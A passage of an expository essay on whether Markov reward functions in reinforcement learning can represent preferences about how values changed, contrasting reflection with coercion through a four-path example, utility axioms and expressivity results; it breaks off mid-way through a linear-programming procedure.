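# Can Markovian reward functions express preferences about how one's values changed?

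## What a Markov reward is, and the question about value change

A Markov reward function assigns a number to each step of a process. The number depends on the situation before the step, the action and the situation after it, but not on anything that happened earlier. Such functions are the standard way to state an agent's aim in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act from numerical feedback. Decision theorists study the closely related problem of when a person's preferences over a whole course of events can be expressed as a sum of numbers for its parts.

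Suppose Ines and Tomas both used to put their careers first and now put religious devotion first. Ines changed through several years of reading, argument and doubt. Tomas joined a group that cut him off from his friends and threatened him until he believed. They now hold the same values with the same firmness, and each could still go back. Many people would leave Ines alone but want someone to undo what happened to Tomas, and they would want the same for themselves in either position. This is a process preference, which is a preference about how values change rather than which values result.

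Ines and Tomas have the same present state, so a reward that depends only on that state gives them the same number. Whether another Markov reward can give them different numbers depends on what inputs the reward may take and what a "state" includes.

### States, histories and returns

A state is a model's description of the present situation. An action is something the agent can do there, and a transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates these with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. The reward is 1 for each can it collects. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3. The chapter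 also allows wholly mental states, such as being unsure where an object is, so a modeller may put a person's current values into the state.

A history is the full sequence of states and actions so far (many papers say "trajectory"), and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay:

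r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that finds three cans, runs low on battery and then recharges has a return of 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3. If it searches again instead and the battery dies, the return is 3 + 0.9 × (−3) = 0.3. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action.

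The robot cannot know whether its battery will last, so choosing to search means choosing a lottery, which is decision theory's term for a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between lotteries, because it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that someone who prefers x to y and y to z may still be unable to choose between y for certain and a coin flip between x and z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences between lotteries provide the missing measure if they meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries. The comparisons never run in a circle. If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it is. Finally, mixing the same third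 lottery, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison never reverses it. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the numbers assigned to a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely, as with temperature. When the outcomes are whole histories, the number for a history ξ is its history utility, U(ξ).

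### The word "Markov"

People apply the word to the world, to the reward and to the policy, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Dynamics are Markov when the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A reward is Markov when the number for a step depends only on that step. A policy is memoryless when the choice of action depends only on the current state. (In their lecture slides He and Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, use "Markov policy" a little more loosely, for a rule that may also consult the clock.)

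A world with Markov dynamics can have a reward that is not Markov. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) formally defines transition probabilities that take only the present state and action as input, and a reward function that takes the entire history. In the paper's running example, an agent moves around an office and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching its sub-tasks in the right order. The reward for arriving at a location therefore depends on where the agent has already been, even though its movements depend only on its current location and action.

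An agent with a Markov reward can still base its actions on its past, but it gains nothing by doing so, because in a finite Markov decision process some memoryless policy does at least as well as every other policy. This guarantee no longer holds when the reward depends on the history. For example, an agent in the office needs to remember whether it has done the first sub-task to know whether it should now head for the second.

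Under Markov dynamics, the present state contains everything that bears on what will happen. It does not follow that the state also contains everything that bears on what would be good, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who find this second assumption reasonable, state it as an extra axiom about preferences. The case of Ines and Tomas depends on whether one accepts that axiom. Even if their prospects from today have identical probabilities, someone can still hold that his change should be undone and hers need not be.

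### Rewards on states, actions and transitions

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, count a reward as Markov if it depends on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, but not on the history. A reward on states, R(s), can favour a full battery but cannot depend on how it became full. A reward on state–action pairs, R(s,a), can penalise searching on a low battery. A reward on transitions, R(s,a,s′), can limit that penalty to searches that end in a rescue.

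Textbooks often treat the choice between R(s,a) and R(s,a,s′) as a matter of convenience, because one can average a transition reward over the possible next states, as He and Cevher do, to get a reward on state–action pairs. Suppose a search on a low battery brings in two cans (reward 2) with probability 0.8 and ends in a rescue (reward −3) with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1. Replacing the two rewards with this average preserves the expected return of every policy, but the successful search and the one that ended in a rescue now both score 1. Averaging therefore doesn't affect comparisons between policies in a fixed environment, but it removes information needed to rank histories, and process preferences appear to be about histories.

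### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that an agent maximising its expected total reward over time is a good model for "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Philosophers have also taken an interest in it. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a conference session about reward, decision-making and moral cognition that Sutton shared with the philosopher of mind Julia Haas.

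If the reward hypothesis holds for all goals, then the wish that one's values change by reflection and not by force is also a wish for a larger sum of rewards. Process preferences like this one are a natural place to look for an exception, because practitioners usually advise against rewarding how an agent does something. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. This is good advice for chess, but for someone with a process preference, how a change happens is part of what they want achieved.

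The hypothesis can be tested only if goals can be defined separately from the rewards that encode them. Abel and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment in which Alice first chooses a task and then asks whether any reward function would convey it to Bob, a learning agent who maximises reward. They proved that for some tasks in some environments, no Markov reward function does. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to a language. A single reward of 7 or a sequence such as 2, −1, 0, 4 has no meaning by itself. The numbers get their meaning from the preferences they reproduce once someone has fixed a way of adding them up. As with any language, we can then ask what rewards cannot express.

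Everything here depends on the restriction to Markov rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, observe that without it the hypothesis is trivially true of anyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Let h be the history so far and t the next step, and set the reward for t to the amount by which it changes the utility of the history:

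r(t; h) = U(h followed by t) − U(h)

In the sum of these rewards, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the utility of the complete history remains (taking the utility of the empty history to be zero). So if a history utility can represent a process preference, a reward can express it too. But this reward may require memory of the whole history, and an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward exists only if the preferences meet a further condition, which people may reasonably reject.

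History-dependent rewards can express more than Markov rewards, but there are reasons to keep the Markov restriction. One is that it lets an agent find the best action by dynamic programming, computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, without tracking every route by which it could have arrived. Abel and colleagues add that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes a general history-based reward a poor target for learning. They also note that economists, biologists and psychologists mostly use "reward" to mean the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the price of a solar panel, and a Markov reward fits that usage. These are good reasons to prefer a Markov reward where one is available, but they have no bearing on whether such a reward can express a person's preferences about value change.

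### The four-path example

A very small model is enough to pose the question. A person starts with values A. At the first step the action is either "reflect" or "coerce", and both lead with certainty to the same state, in which the person has values B. At the second step the action is either "keep", which leaves B in place, or "undo", which restores A. That gives four histories:

- reflect, then keep: A → B → B
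- reflect, then undo: A → B → A
- coerce, then keep: A → B → B
- coerce, then undo: A → B → A

The action names describe what happens but don't specify who chooses it. That might be the person, a parent, a doctor or a machine.

Under R(s), "reflect, then keep" and "coerce, then keep" run through the same states in the same order, so every such reward gives them the same return and cannot distinguish Ines from Tomas. R(s,a) can separate them by giving "coerce" a lower reward than "reflect". R(s,a,s′) adds nothing in this model, because each action has only one possible result. It would help if coercion sometimes failed and one wanted to count only the successful attempts. None of these rewards can make the reward for "keep" depend on the action before it, so none can favour keeping after reflection and undoing after coercion. A memoryless policy is similarly limited, because it has to treat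 B the same way whichever route led there. Adding a clock would not help, because both routes reach B at the same time.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a running example with almost the same structure, though theirs isn't about value change. An agent goes from a starting state through one of two intermediate states to a common state, and then on to one of two final states. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow any ordering of the four routes, including orderings under which an agent in the common state must remember its route to decide where to go next. The only structural difference is that their routes pass through different intermediate states, while those in the four-path example differ only in the actions taken before the common state. If the four-path example had an intermediate state for "undergoing coercion", even R(s) could penalise the coercion. What a reward on states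 can express therefore depends partly on how finely the modeller divides time. But finer time steps don't make the choice between keep and undo depend on the route, as long as the routes meet again before that choice.

The four-path example makes the strong assumption that the routes meet in literally the same state. A real Tomas would probably remember the threats, and he might be afraid to voice a doubt or have lost the friends he could have talked to about it. A description of him that included these things would differ from a description of Ines. By the textbook's standard, a state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference for the future, so the assumption is legitimate only if such traces don't affect what happens next. A modeller could also deliberately record the route in the state, but there would then be two middle states instead of one. The example excludes both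 the traces and the record, so that only the past distinguishes the coerced person from the reflective one.

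## Four ways of caring about how a value changed, and the reward each requires

Someone who cares how values change has to assign a number to each history in the four-path example. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) guarantee that such numbers exist, but allow any four numbers. A Markov reward function is more restrictive because it builds the numbers from parts that the histories share. "Keep" and "coerce" each occur in two of the histories, and the reward for each has to be the same in both histories where it occurs.

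Here are four preferences that a person might hold:

| Preference | Reflect, keep | Reflect, undo | Coerce, keep | Coerce, undo | What can express it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the resulting values matter | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | A number for each final state |
| Coercion is a one-off cost | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | A sum of step rewards |
| Life after coercion counts half | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Step rewards and a positive multiplier |
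| Reflected changes should stand, coerced ones should not | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 | None of these |

The four people agree about reflection and differ only about coercion. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh identified three axioms that sort such preferences, from strictest to weakest: path-obliviousness, additivity and memorylessness. Preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions satisfy each axiom exactly when the history utility has a particular form.

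Let t be a single step and τ a stretch of history of any length, so that t·τ is t followed by τ. The empty history is ε. The function u gives the utility of a stretch, with u(ε) = 0. We write ≿ for "at least as good as" and ~ for "exactly as good as".

### Only the resulting values matter

Someone with this preference doesn't care how their values changed. A life with values B is worth 10, a life with values A is worth 6, and Ines and Tomas are equally well off. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh compare this attitude to chess, freestyle swimming and tennis, where only the final result matters, unlike gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where how the athlete performs matters too.

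Path-obliviousness is the axiom behind the chess attitude. Take a comparison between two lotteries over histories, and replace equally probable parts of the two with other histories that end in the same states with the same probabilities. The replacements may start somewhere else and follow other routes. The axiom requires the comparison to come out as before. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that preferences satisfy it, along with the four basic conditions, if and only if some function φ of states gives every history from s to s′ the utility

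u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

They call φ a potential function, and they assume that at least one state exists from which the agent can reach all the others.

The proof begins with two histories, τ₁ and τ₂, that share a start and an end. The axiom lets us substitute each for the other, so τ₁ ≿ τ₂ holds if and only if τ₂ ≿ τ₁ does. By completeness at least one of these holds, so both do, and the two histories are equally good. Path-obliviousness also implies the additivity axiom described below, which makes the utility of a history the sum of the utilities of its parts. Let φ(s) be the utility of any history from a fixed home state to s. A history that goes from home to s and then along τ to s′ has utility φ(s) + u(τ). Because it runs from home to s′, its utility is also φ(s′), so u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s).

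With φ(A) = 6 and φ(B) = 10, the four histories get 4, 0, 4 and 0. Adding 6 to each gives the numbers in the table without changing how the histories compare. Someone coerced into B and then restored to A scores 0, the same as someone who never changed, so on this view Tomas would have lost nothing once he had his old values back.

A reward for this preference gives 4 for a move from A to B and −4 for a move back. Without the −4, it would favour someone who changes back and forth as often as possible. Abel and Ho describe the same problem with a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but has no matching aversion to slower days. Her best strategy is to get slower and improve again, over and over.

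### Coercion as a one-off cost

A woman whose parents forced her to practise the violin may resent being forced all her life and still see no reason to give up the violin. The utilities 10, 6, 5 and 1 represent this attitude to value change. Coercion lowers utility by 5 whether B is kept or undone, and keeping B is 4 better than undoing it, with or without coercion.

Step rewards of 0 for "reflect", −5 for "coerce", 10 for "keep" and 6 for "undo" give the required totals. These rewards depend only on the state and the action. A reward that depends on the state alone can't produce these totals, because it would be the same for both routes.

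The matching axiom is additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two pasts that end in the same state, L and M two lotteries over what follows, N and K any other lotteries, and p any probability. Additivity requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

holds if and only if the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Exchanging one past for another, with equal probability on both sides, must never change the verdict. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that the axiom is hard to interpret, and they suggest judging it by what it implies. If some parts of a history are already fixed and others are still open, a person with additive preferences can choose each open part separately and ignore the fixed ones.

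They proved that the axiom holds, along with the four basic conditions, if and only if the utility of a history is a plain sum of rewards:

u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

The proof turns on a lottery that gives an even chance of τ or ε. Writing its two halves in either order makes no difference, so

½τ + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½τ

Additivity allows us to put the step t in front of the first half on each side:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ

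Taking expected utilities and doubling gives u(t·τ) + u(ε) = u(t) + u(τ). Since u(ε) = 0, the step t contributes a fixed amount u(t), which we can call its reward. Repeating the argument for each step shows that the utility of the whole history is the sum of its rewards.

Additive preferences are also easy to find out. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a person's comparisons between lotteries starting from one state determine all their comparisons from every state reachable from it. We could ask someone who still has values A and work out what their answers imply for choices made with values B.

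### Life after coercion counts half

Someone else might think that a life built on values others forced on a person is less fully that person's own, so the good in it counts for less. More good in such a life is still better than less. If the good counts half as much, the utilities are 10, 6, 5 and 3.

These numbers put the four histories in the same order as 10, 6, 5 and 1, so no choice between certain outcomes can tell the two preferences apart. They differ in how much keeping B matters after coercion, which is 4 when coercion is a one-off cost and 2 when life after it counts half. Lotteries bring this out. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a person will reflect or undergo coercion, and we compare two plans made before the toss:

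- Plan 1: keep after reflection, undo after coercion.
- Plan 2: undo after reflection, keep after coercion.

If coercion carries a one-off penalty, the plans are worth the same, (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 for plan 1 and (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 for plan 2. If life after coercion counts half as much, plan 1 is worth (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 and plan 2 is still worth 5.5. But each plan includes "reflect", "coerce", "keep" and "undo" with probability one half each, so any sum of step rewards gives both plans the same expected total and can't express a preference for plan 1. A constant discount factor doesn't help, because it shrinks the second step's reward by the same proportion on every route.

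A reward multiplier does work. It is a positive factor attached to a step, and it scales the value of everything after that step. For example, "reflect" and "coerce" can both have a reward of 0, with a multiplier of 1 for "reflect" and 0.5 for "coerce". If "keep" has a reward of 10 and "undo" a reward of 6, the coerced histories are worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.5 × 6 = 3.

Memorylessness is the axiom that permits such multipliers. For every past τ that ends in a state s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s,

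τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M

The past may change how good the two futures are, but never which of them is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that this condition, added to the basic four, is equivalent to a utility of the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0

To see why, fix a step t and consider all the lotteries that could follow it. We can score each lottery L by u(L), or by u(t·L), its utility with t in front. Memorylessness means that both scores rank the lotteries identically. Both are also expected utilities, so they can differ only in their zero and their unit, which gives u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L). The multiplier m(t) must be positive because a negative one would reverse the ranking. Conversely, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number never changes a ranking, so every utility of this form is memoryless.

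An agent with such preferences doesn't need to remember its past to act well. After a past τ, its total utility is u(τ) plus the product of the multipliers so far times the utility of what follows. Since u(τ) is already fixed and the product is positive, the past doesn't change which continuation is best. In the four-path example, keeping B is best on both routes, as it was when coercion carried a one-off penalty.

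Multipliers have some odd consequences. They compound, so two episodes of coercion reduce the weight of later life to a quarter. They also scale bad things along with good ones. If an illness would make the rest of a life worth −8, it makes the rest of a coerced life worth only −4. A single multiplier can't express the view that coercion makes later happiness less valuable but later suffering no less bad.

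Whether this counts as a Markov reward depends partly on the definition. r(t) and m(t) each depend only on the step, but "keep" adds 10 to the total after reflection and 5 after coercion, so its contribution depends on the history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat the arrangement as a generalisation of the Markov decision process, with two numbers per step instead of one. If "Markov reward" means one number per step, added up with at most a constant discount, then no Markov reward can express the view that life after coercion counts half as much.

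### Reflected changes should stand, coerced ones should not

Most people who would leave Ines alone and want someone to undo what happened to Tomas have a stronger preference than either of the last two. They want to keep a change that came from reflection (10 against 6) and to undo the same change if it came from coercion (5 against 2). No sum of step rewards can produce 10, 6, 2 and 5, and the proof takes two lines:

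u(reflect, keep) + u(coerce, undo) = r(reflect) + r(keep) + r(coerce) + r(undo) = u(reflect, undo) + u(coerce, keep)

But 10 + 5 = 15, and 6 + 2 = 8.

Allowing positive multipliers doesn't solve the problem. Under the formula for memoryless preferences, the gap between keeping and undoing is m(reflect) × [u(keep) − u(undo)] after reflection and m(coerce) × [u(keep) − u(undo)] after coercion. Since the bracket is the same in both and the multipliers are positive, the two gaps must have the same sign. But the gap is 10 − 6 = 4 after reflection and 2 − 5 = −3 after coercion.

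Any utilities that put "keep" above "undo" after reflection and below it after coercion lead to the same contradiction. Unlike the argument about half weights, this one doesn't need lotteries, because the preference reverses the ranking of "keep" and "undo". As a utility over histories, the preference still meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and a reward that can depend on the whole history can express it.

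Allowing negative multipliers would fit the numbers. If "reflect" keeps a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and "coerce" has a reward of 9.5 and a multiplier of −0.75, then "coerce, keep" comes to 9.5 − 0.75 × 10 = 2 and "coerce, undo" comes to 9.5 − 0.75 × 6 = 5. But this also reverses every other preference about life after coercion, including the preference for health over illness, which people who want coerced changes undone still hold. Suppose a third option is to keep B and suffer a painful illness, which after reflection would be worth only 4. After coercion it would be worth 9.5 − 0.75 × 4 = 6.5, more than either keeping B in good health or going back to A.

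If the agent controls both steps, the failure may matter very little. The rewards for a one-off penalty already rank "reflect, keep" first, so an agent that maximises them will reflect and then keep the result. The failure matters more when someone else, or chance, decides the first step. If a fair coin decides it, keeping after reflection and undoing after coercion is worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 on average. An agent that can't remember the route can always keep, for (10 + 2)/2 = 6, always undo, for (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, or randomise and get something in between. That difference matters for Tomas, or for whoever finds him.

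### Preferences over all histories

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh compare only histories that can occur in a given Markov process. Bowling and colleagues consider preferences over all finite histories of observations and actions, including histories that could never happen in the agent's environment. That environment need not be Markov. They define goals independently of the environment, which then limits which histories an agent can bring about.

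To the basic four conditions Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. It expresses the idea of a multiplier entirely in terms of preferences, without assuming any utilities. Suppose that putting a step t in front of two histories, A and B, shrinks the gap between them by a factor γ:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ[u(A) − u(B)]

(A and B stand for any two histories here, not for values.) Move the negative terms to the other side and divide everything by 1 + γ. Each side is then the expected utility of a lottery, and we can state the same condition as an indifference between two lotteries:

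1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

The axiom requires this for all A and B, with a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 for every step t. When γ(t) = 1, both probabilities are one half, so the person faces an even chance of two histories and doesn't care which one has t in front of it.

The half-weight preference passes this test. Here t is "coerce", γ is 0.5, and the two histories are "keep" and "undo", so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The left side is (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 6 = 16/3, and the right side is (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 10 = 16/3. If 2 and 5 replace 5 and 3, the two sides are equal only when γ = −0.75, the same negative multiplier as before, which the axiom forbids.

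Bowling and colleagues' main result, the Markov Reward Theorem, is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r(t) and factors γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every history h. Most of the proof consists of choosing the right B. If B is the empty history, whose utility is zero, the indifference reduces to u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), and u(t) is the reward. Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that recovers the rewards and factors by sorting histories of at most two steps and finding the odds at which the person is indifferent between each of them and a gamble on the best and worst.

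Bowling and colleagues call r a Markov reward even when γ changes from step to step, so in their terms a Markov reward can express the view that life after coercion counts half as much. The preferences determine the kind of objective. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant γ of 1 gives total or average reward, and a γ of 0 at certain steps divides life into separate episodes.

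Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ = 1 everywhere, and to memorylessness if γ is allowed to exceed 1. The second equivalence requires γ to be greater than 0, which their proof assumes. If γ(coerce) were 0, nothing that happened after coercion would matter, but memorylessness requires a better future to stay better whatever came before it.

### Prospects, and multipliers above 1

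Both results build on *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which starts from preferences over prospects rather than histories. A prospect is a state and a policy to follow from it, so it includes everything that might happen, with the uncertainty unresolved. Pitis doubts that people can rank bare histories without further assumptions. If an agent took a risk and escaped harm, for example, it is unclear whether we should judge the history by what happened or by what could have happened. Histories of value change raise the same difficulty, because the steps Ines took don't show whether she could have turned back.

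Pitis uses seven axioms. Four are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth makes two policies equally good if they produce the same process from the same starting state. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires today's preferences about tomorrow's choices to match tomorrow's preferences. The last requires that what happens after n steps matters less and less as n grows. Together they give

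U(s, a then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × expected U(s′, Π)

where Π is the policy after the first action and Γ is a positive factor. This is the same shape as the formula for memoryless preferences, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain with a single added axiom.

Pitis allows Γ to exceed 1 at some steps, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh with their multiplier, while Bowling and colleagues don't. The difference would matter to someone who thinks that reflection makes everything after it count double. There is an older argument against such factors, which Pitis traces to the economists Meyer and Epstein. Put "reflect", with a multiplier of 2 and a reward of 0, in front of some history with a utility other than zero. Its utility doubles. Do it again and it doubles again, so utility grows without limit, and anyone who insists that the utilities of histories are bounded has to reject the multiplier.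 Pitis replies that the argument relies on histories that may be impossible. It makes no sense to ask a chess program to evaluate a game in which the same opening move occurs forever, and presumably nobody can reflect their way from A to B an unlimited number of times in a row either. This seems right to me-

 at least for a model of a single human life, in which the number of such changes is small.

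### Does rationality require memorylessness?

The preference for keeping reflected changes and undoing coerced ones fails only one of these tests, memorylessness, and therefore also the stricter axioms that imply it. If rationality required memorylessness, the fault would lie with the person rather than the reward. Abel and Ho treat such axioms more as choices, comparing them to rules of logic, where some logicians reject even the law of excluded middle. They leave open which other axioms for goals might be worth exploring.

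Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction, arguing that a state that is enough to forecast the future should also be enough to judge it. But a state is enough for forecasting when knowing the past wouldn't improve the forecast, and that has nothing to do with what anyone values. Suppose a shed holds two identical bicycles, one bought and one stolen. The same facts predict how each will ride tomorrow, but the owner of the shed may still want to keep the first and return the second, and few people would call that irrational.

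A defender of the memorylessness axiom could answer that the theft belongs in the description of the present state. Pitis's 2019 paper does something similar by grouping histories that end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of future policies, and treating each group as a new state. Preferences over these new states no longer depend on the past. But this works for any preference about the past, so memorylessness in this sense rules nothing out. The axiom constrains preferences only if something other than the person's preferences determines what a state includes, and then it needs a better defence than the analogy with prediction.

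Pitis gives three other grounds for assuming that preferences ignore history. First, we might consider only choices made at the very start. Second, the usual criteria for an optimal policy in a Markov decision process already imply the assumption. Third, many artificial agents have no memory, so their designers must accept the assumption. These are sensible reasons for a modeller to adopt it, but none shows that a person whose preferences depend on history has made a mistake.

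Someone who wants coerced changes undone avoids the usual problem with circular preferences, which is that a person who has them will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, only poorer. Before the coin toss, the best plan is to keep the change after reflection and undo it after coercion, with a value of 7.5. The person still wants to follow this plan after either outcome, so they carry it out without regret. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops a general theory of such preferences, in which the physical state is Markov but a person may value the same plan differently after a "traumatic" history than after an "elating" one. Haskell imposes dynamic consistency as an axiom, so history-dependent preferences can be as steady over time as memoryless ones.

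Sometimes it is forgetting that makes people unsteady. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent who cares about both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two kinds of value gives:

- play forever: 1.00
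- work forever: 3.00
- play once, then work forever: 3.20
- play twice, then work forever: 3.18

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But an agent that doesn't remember today will face the same choice with the same numbers tomorrow, and will play again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

The solution is to let the weights of the two aims depend on the past. After one day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9, in line with their discount factors. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent works. Pitis proves more generally that when aims may have different discount factors, no memoryless way of combining them can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, dynamic consistency and two further technical conditions while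 also being indifferent wherever every separate aim is indifferent. The problem disappears when the discount factors are equal, so rationality requires only some agents to depend on their history, but it can do so even when each of their aims is memoryless.

A better argument for memorylessness concerns learning, not rationality. Pitis (2019) points out that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, an observer could infer little about future behaviour from past experience. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm needs answers only about histories of one or two steps, because their fifth axiom extends those answers to all other histories. If any detail of a long history might matter, an observer would have to ask about every history separately. This is a good reason to limit how much of the past a preference may depend on. In the four-path example, though, the preference for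 undoing coerced changes depends on only one fact about the past, whether the change came from reflection or coercion.

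## Asking for acceptable behaviour instead of ranked histories

A designer may not need to give every history a number. It might be enough to list the behaviours that would be acceptable. Matching such a list is easier, so a Markov reward might do it even in the example where it could not match the numbers 10, 6, 2 and 5.

Abel and colleagues studied this weaker demand in 2021, using their thought experiment in which Alice chooses a task and Bob maximises the reward she gives him.

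### Three kinds of task

Alice can describe what she wants in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** She sorts Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- **A partial order on policies.** She might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and have no view about the rest.
- **A partial order on histories of a fixed length.** She might favour histories in which Bob reaches a goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty.

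The policies are deterministic and memoryless, so each one assigns one action to each state. Abel and colleagues allow more than a single best policy because a task often involves preferences among failures. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start, although walking into the fire is much worse.

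A reward function realises Alice's order on policies if their start-state values (expected returns from the starting state) fall in that order. It realises her order on histories if the histories' returns fall in that order. A reward function can realise a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a looser sense. In the strict sense, all acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. The looser sense lets acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

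Suppose Alice objects only to "coerce, then keep" in the four-path example. With no discounting, rewards of 1 for "reflect" and "undo" and 0 for "coerce" and "keep" give that policy a value of 0 and the other three at least 1, which meets the looser standard. No rewards meet the strict standard, because if "reflect, keep" ties with "reflect, undo", then "keep" and "undo" have equal rewards, and "coerce, keep" also ties with "coerce, undo". Even under the looser standard, Alice has to reward "undo" more than "keep" to put "coerce, undo" above "coerce, keep", so Bob's favourite policy will be to reflect and then discard the result.

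### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of task, some environment has an instance that no Markov reward realises. One of their counterexamples has two states, left and right. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. But action 2 keeps Bob on the left forever, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same behaviour and has the same value. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of reward, because they assume policies are equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities.

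The other counterexample is harder to dismiss. Bob now visits both states, and Alice wants him to use action 1 in one and action 2 in the other, but doesn't mind which goes where (an exclusive or). If a Markov reward makes action 1 optimal in one state, it is optimal there whatever Bob does in the other. So if both of Alice's acceptable policies are optimal, the two that use the same action in both states are optimal too. Abel and colleagues found that changing the discount factor or where the actions lead doesn't help.

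Their plain-language summary gives a more natural case, in which a robot should go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot has been going, and that can't be determined from its position.

### The exclusive or in the four-path example

In the four-path example, Bob has four deterministic memoryless policies, one for each history. Let Alice accept "reflect, keep" and "coerce, undo" and reject the other two. As with the utilities 10, 6, 2 and 5, the two acceptable policies together collect the same four rewards, equally discounted, as the two unacceptable ones, so

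V(reflect, keep) + V(coerce, undo) = V(reflect, undo) + V(coerce, keep)

If every acceptable policy had a higher value than every unacceptable one, the left side would have to exceed the right side. Therefore, no Markov reward meets even the looser standard.

Alice's list doesn't match those utilities, though. They make "reflect, undo" worth 6 and "coerce, undo" only 5, so any pass mark low enough to include "coerce, undo" would also include "reflect, undo", which her list excludes. She chose the behaviours by whether the second step suits the first, and her list doesn't show how bad she thinks the coercion was.

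Alice could ask for even less by comparing only two pairs of histories, ranking "reflect, keep" above "reflect, undo" and "coerce, undo" above "coerce, keep". The first ranking requires r(keep) > r(undo), and the second requires the opposite.

### Finding a reward or ruling one out

In larger environments Alice may not be able to tell by inspection whether her task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give a procedure that settles the question for any finite environment and produces a suitable reward if there is one. It works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Let ρ(s,a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with an occurrence after n steps counting as γⁿ. Then

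V = sum over all s and a of ρ(s,a) × R(s,a)

The policy and the environment determine ρ, so only the rewards are unknown. Each of Alice's demands is therefore a linear equation or inequality in the rewards, and linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, can handle them all together.

For a set of acceptable policies under the strict standard, the procedure picks one acceptable policy g₀ and looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible, subject to

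V(g) = V(g₀) for every other acceptable policy g

V(f) + ε ≤ V(g₀) for every policy f on the "fringe"

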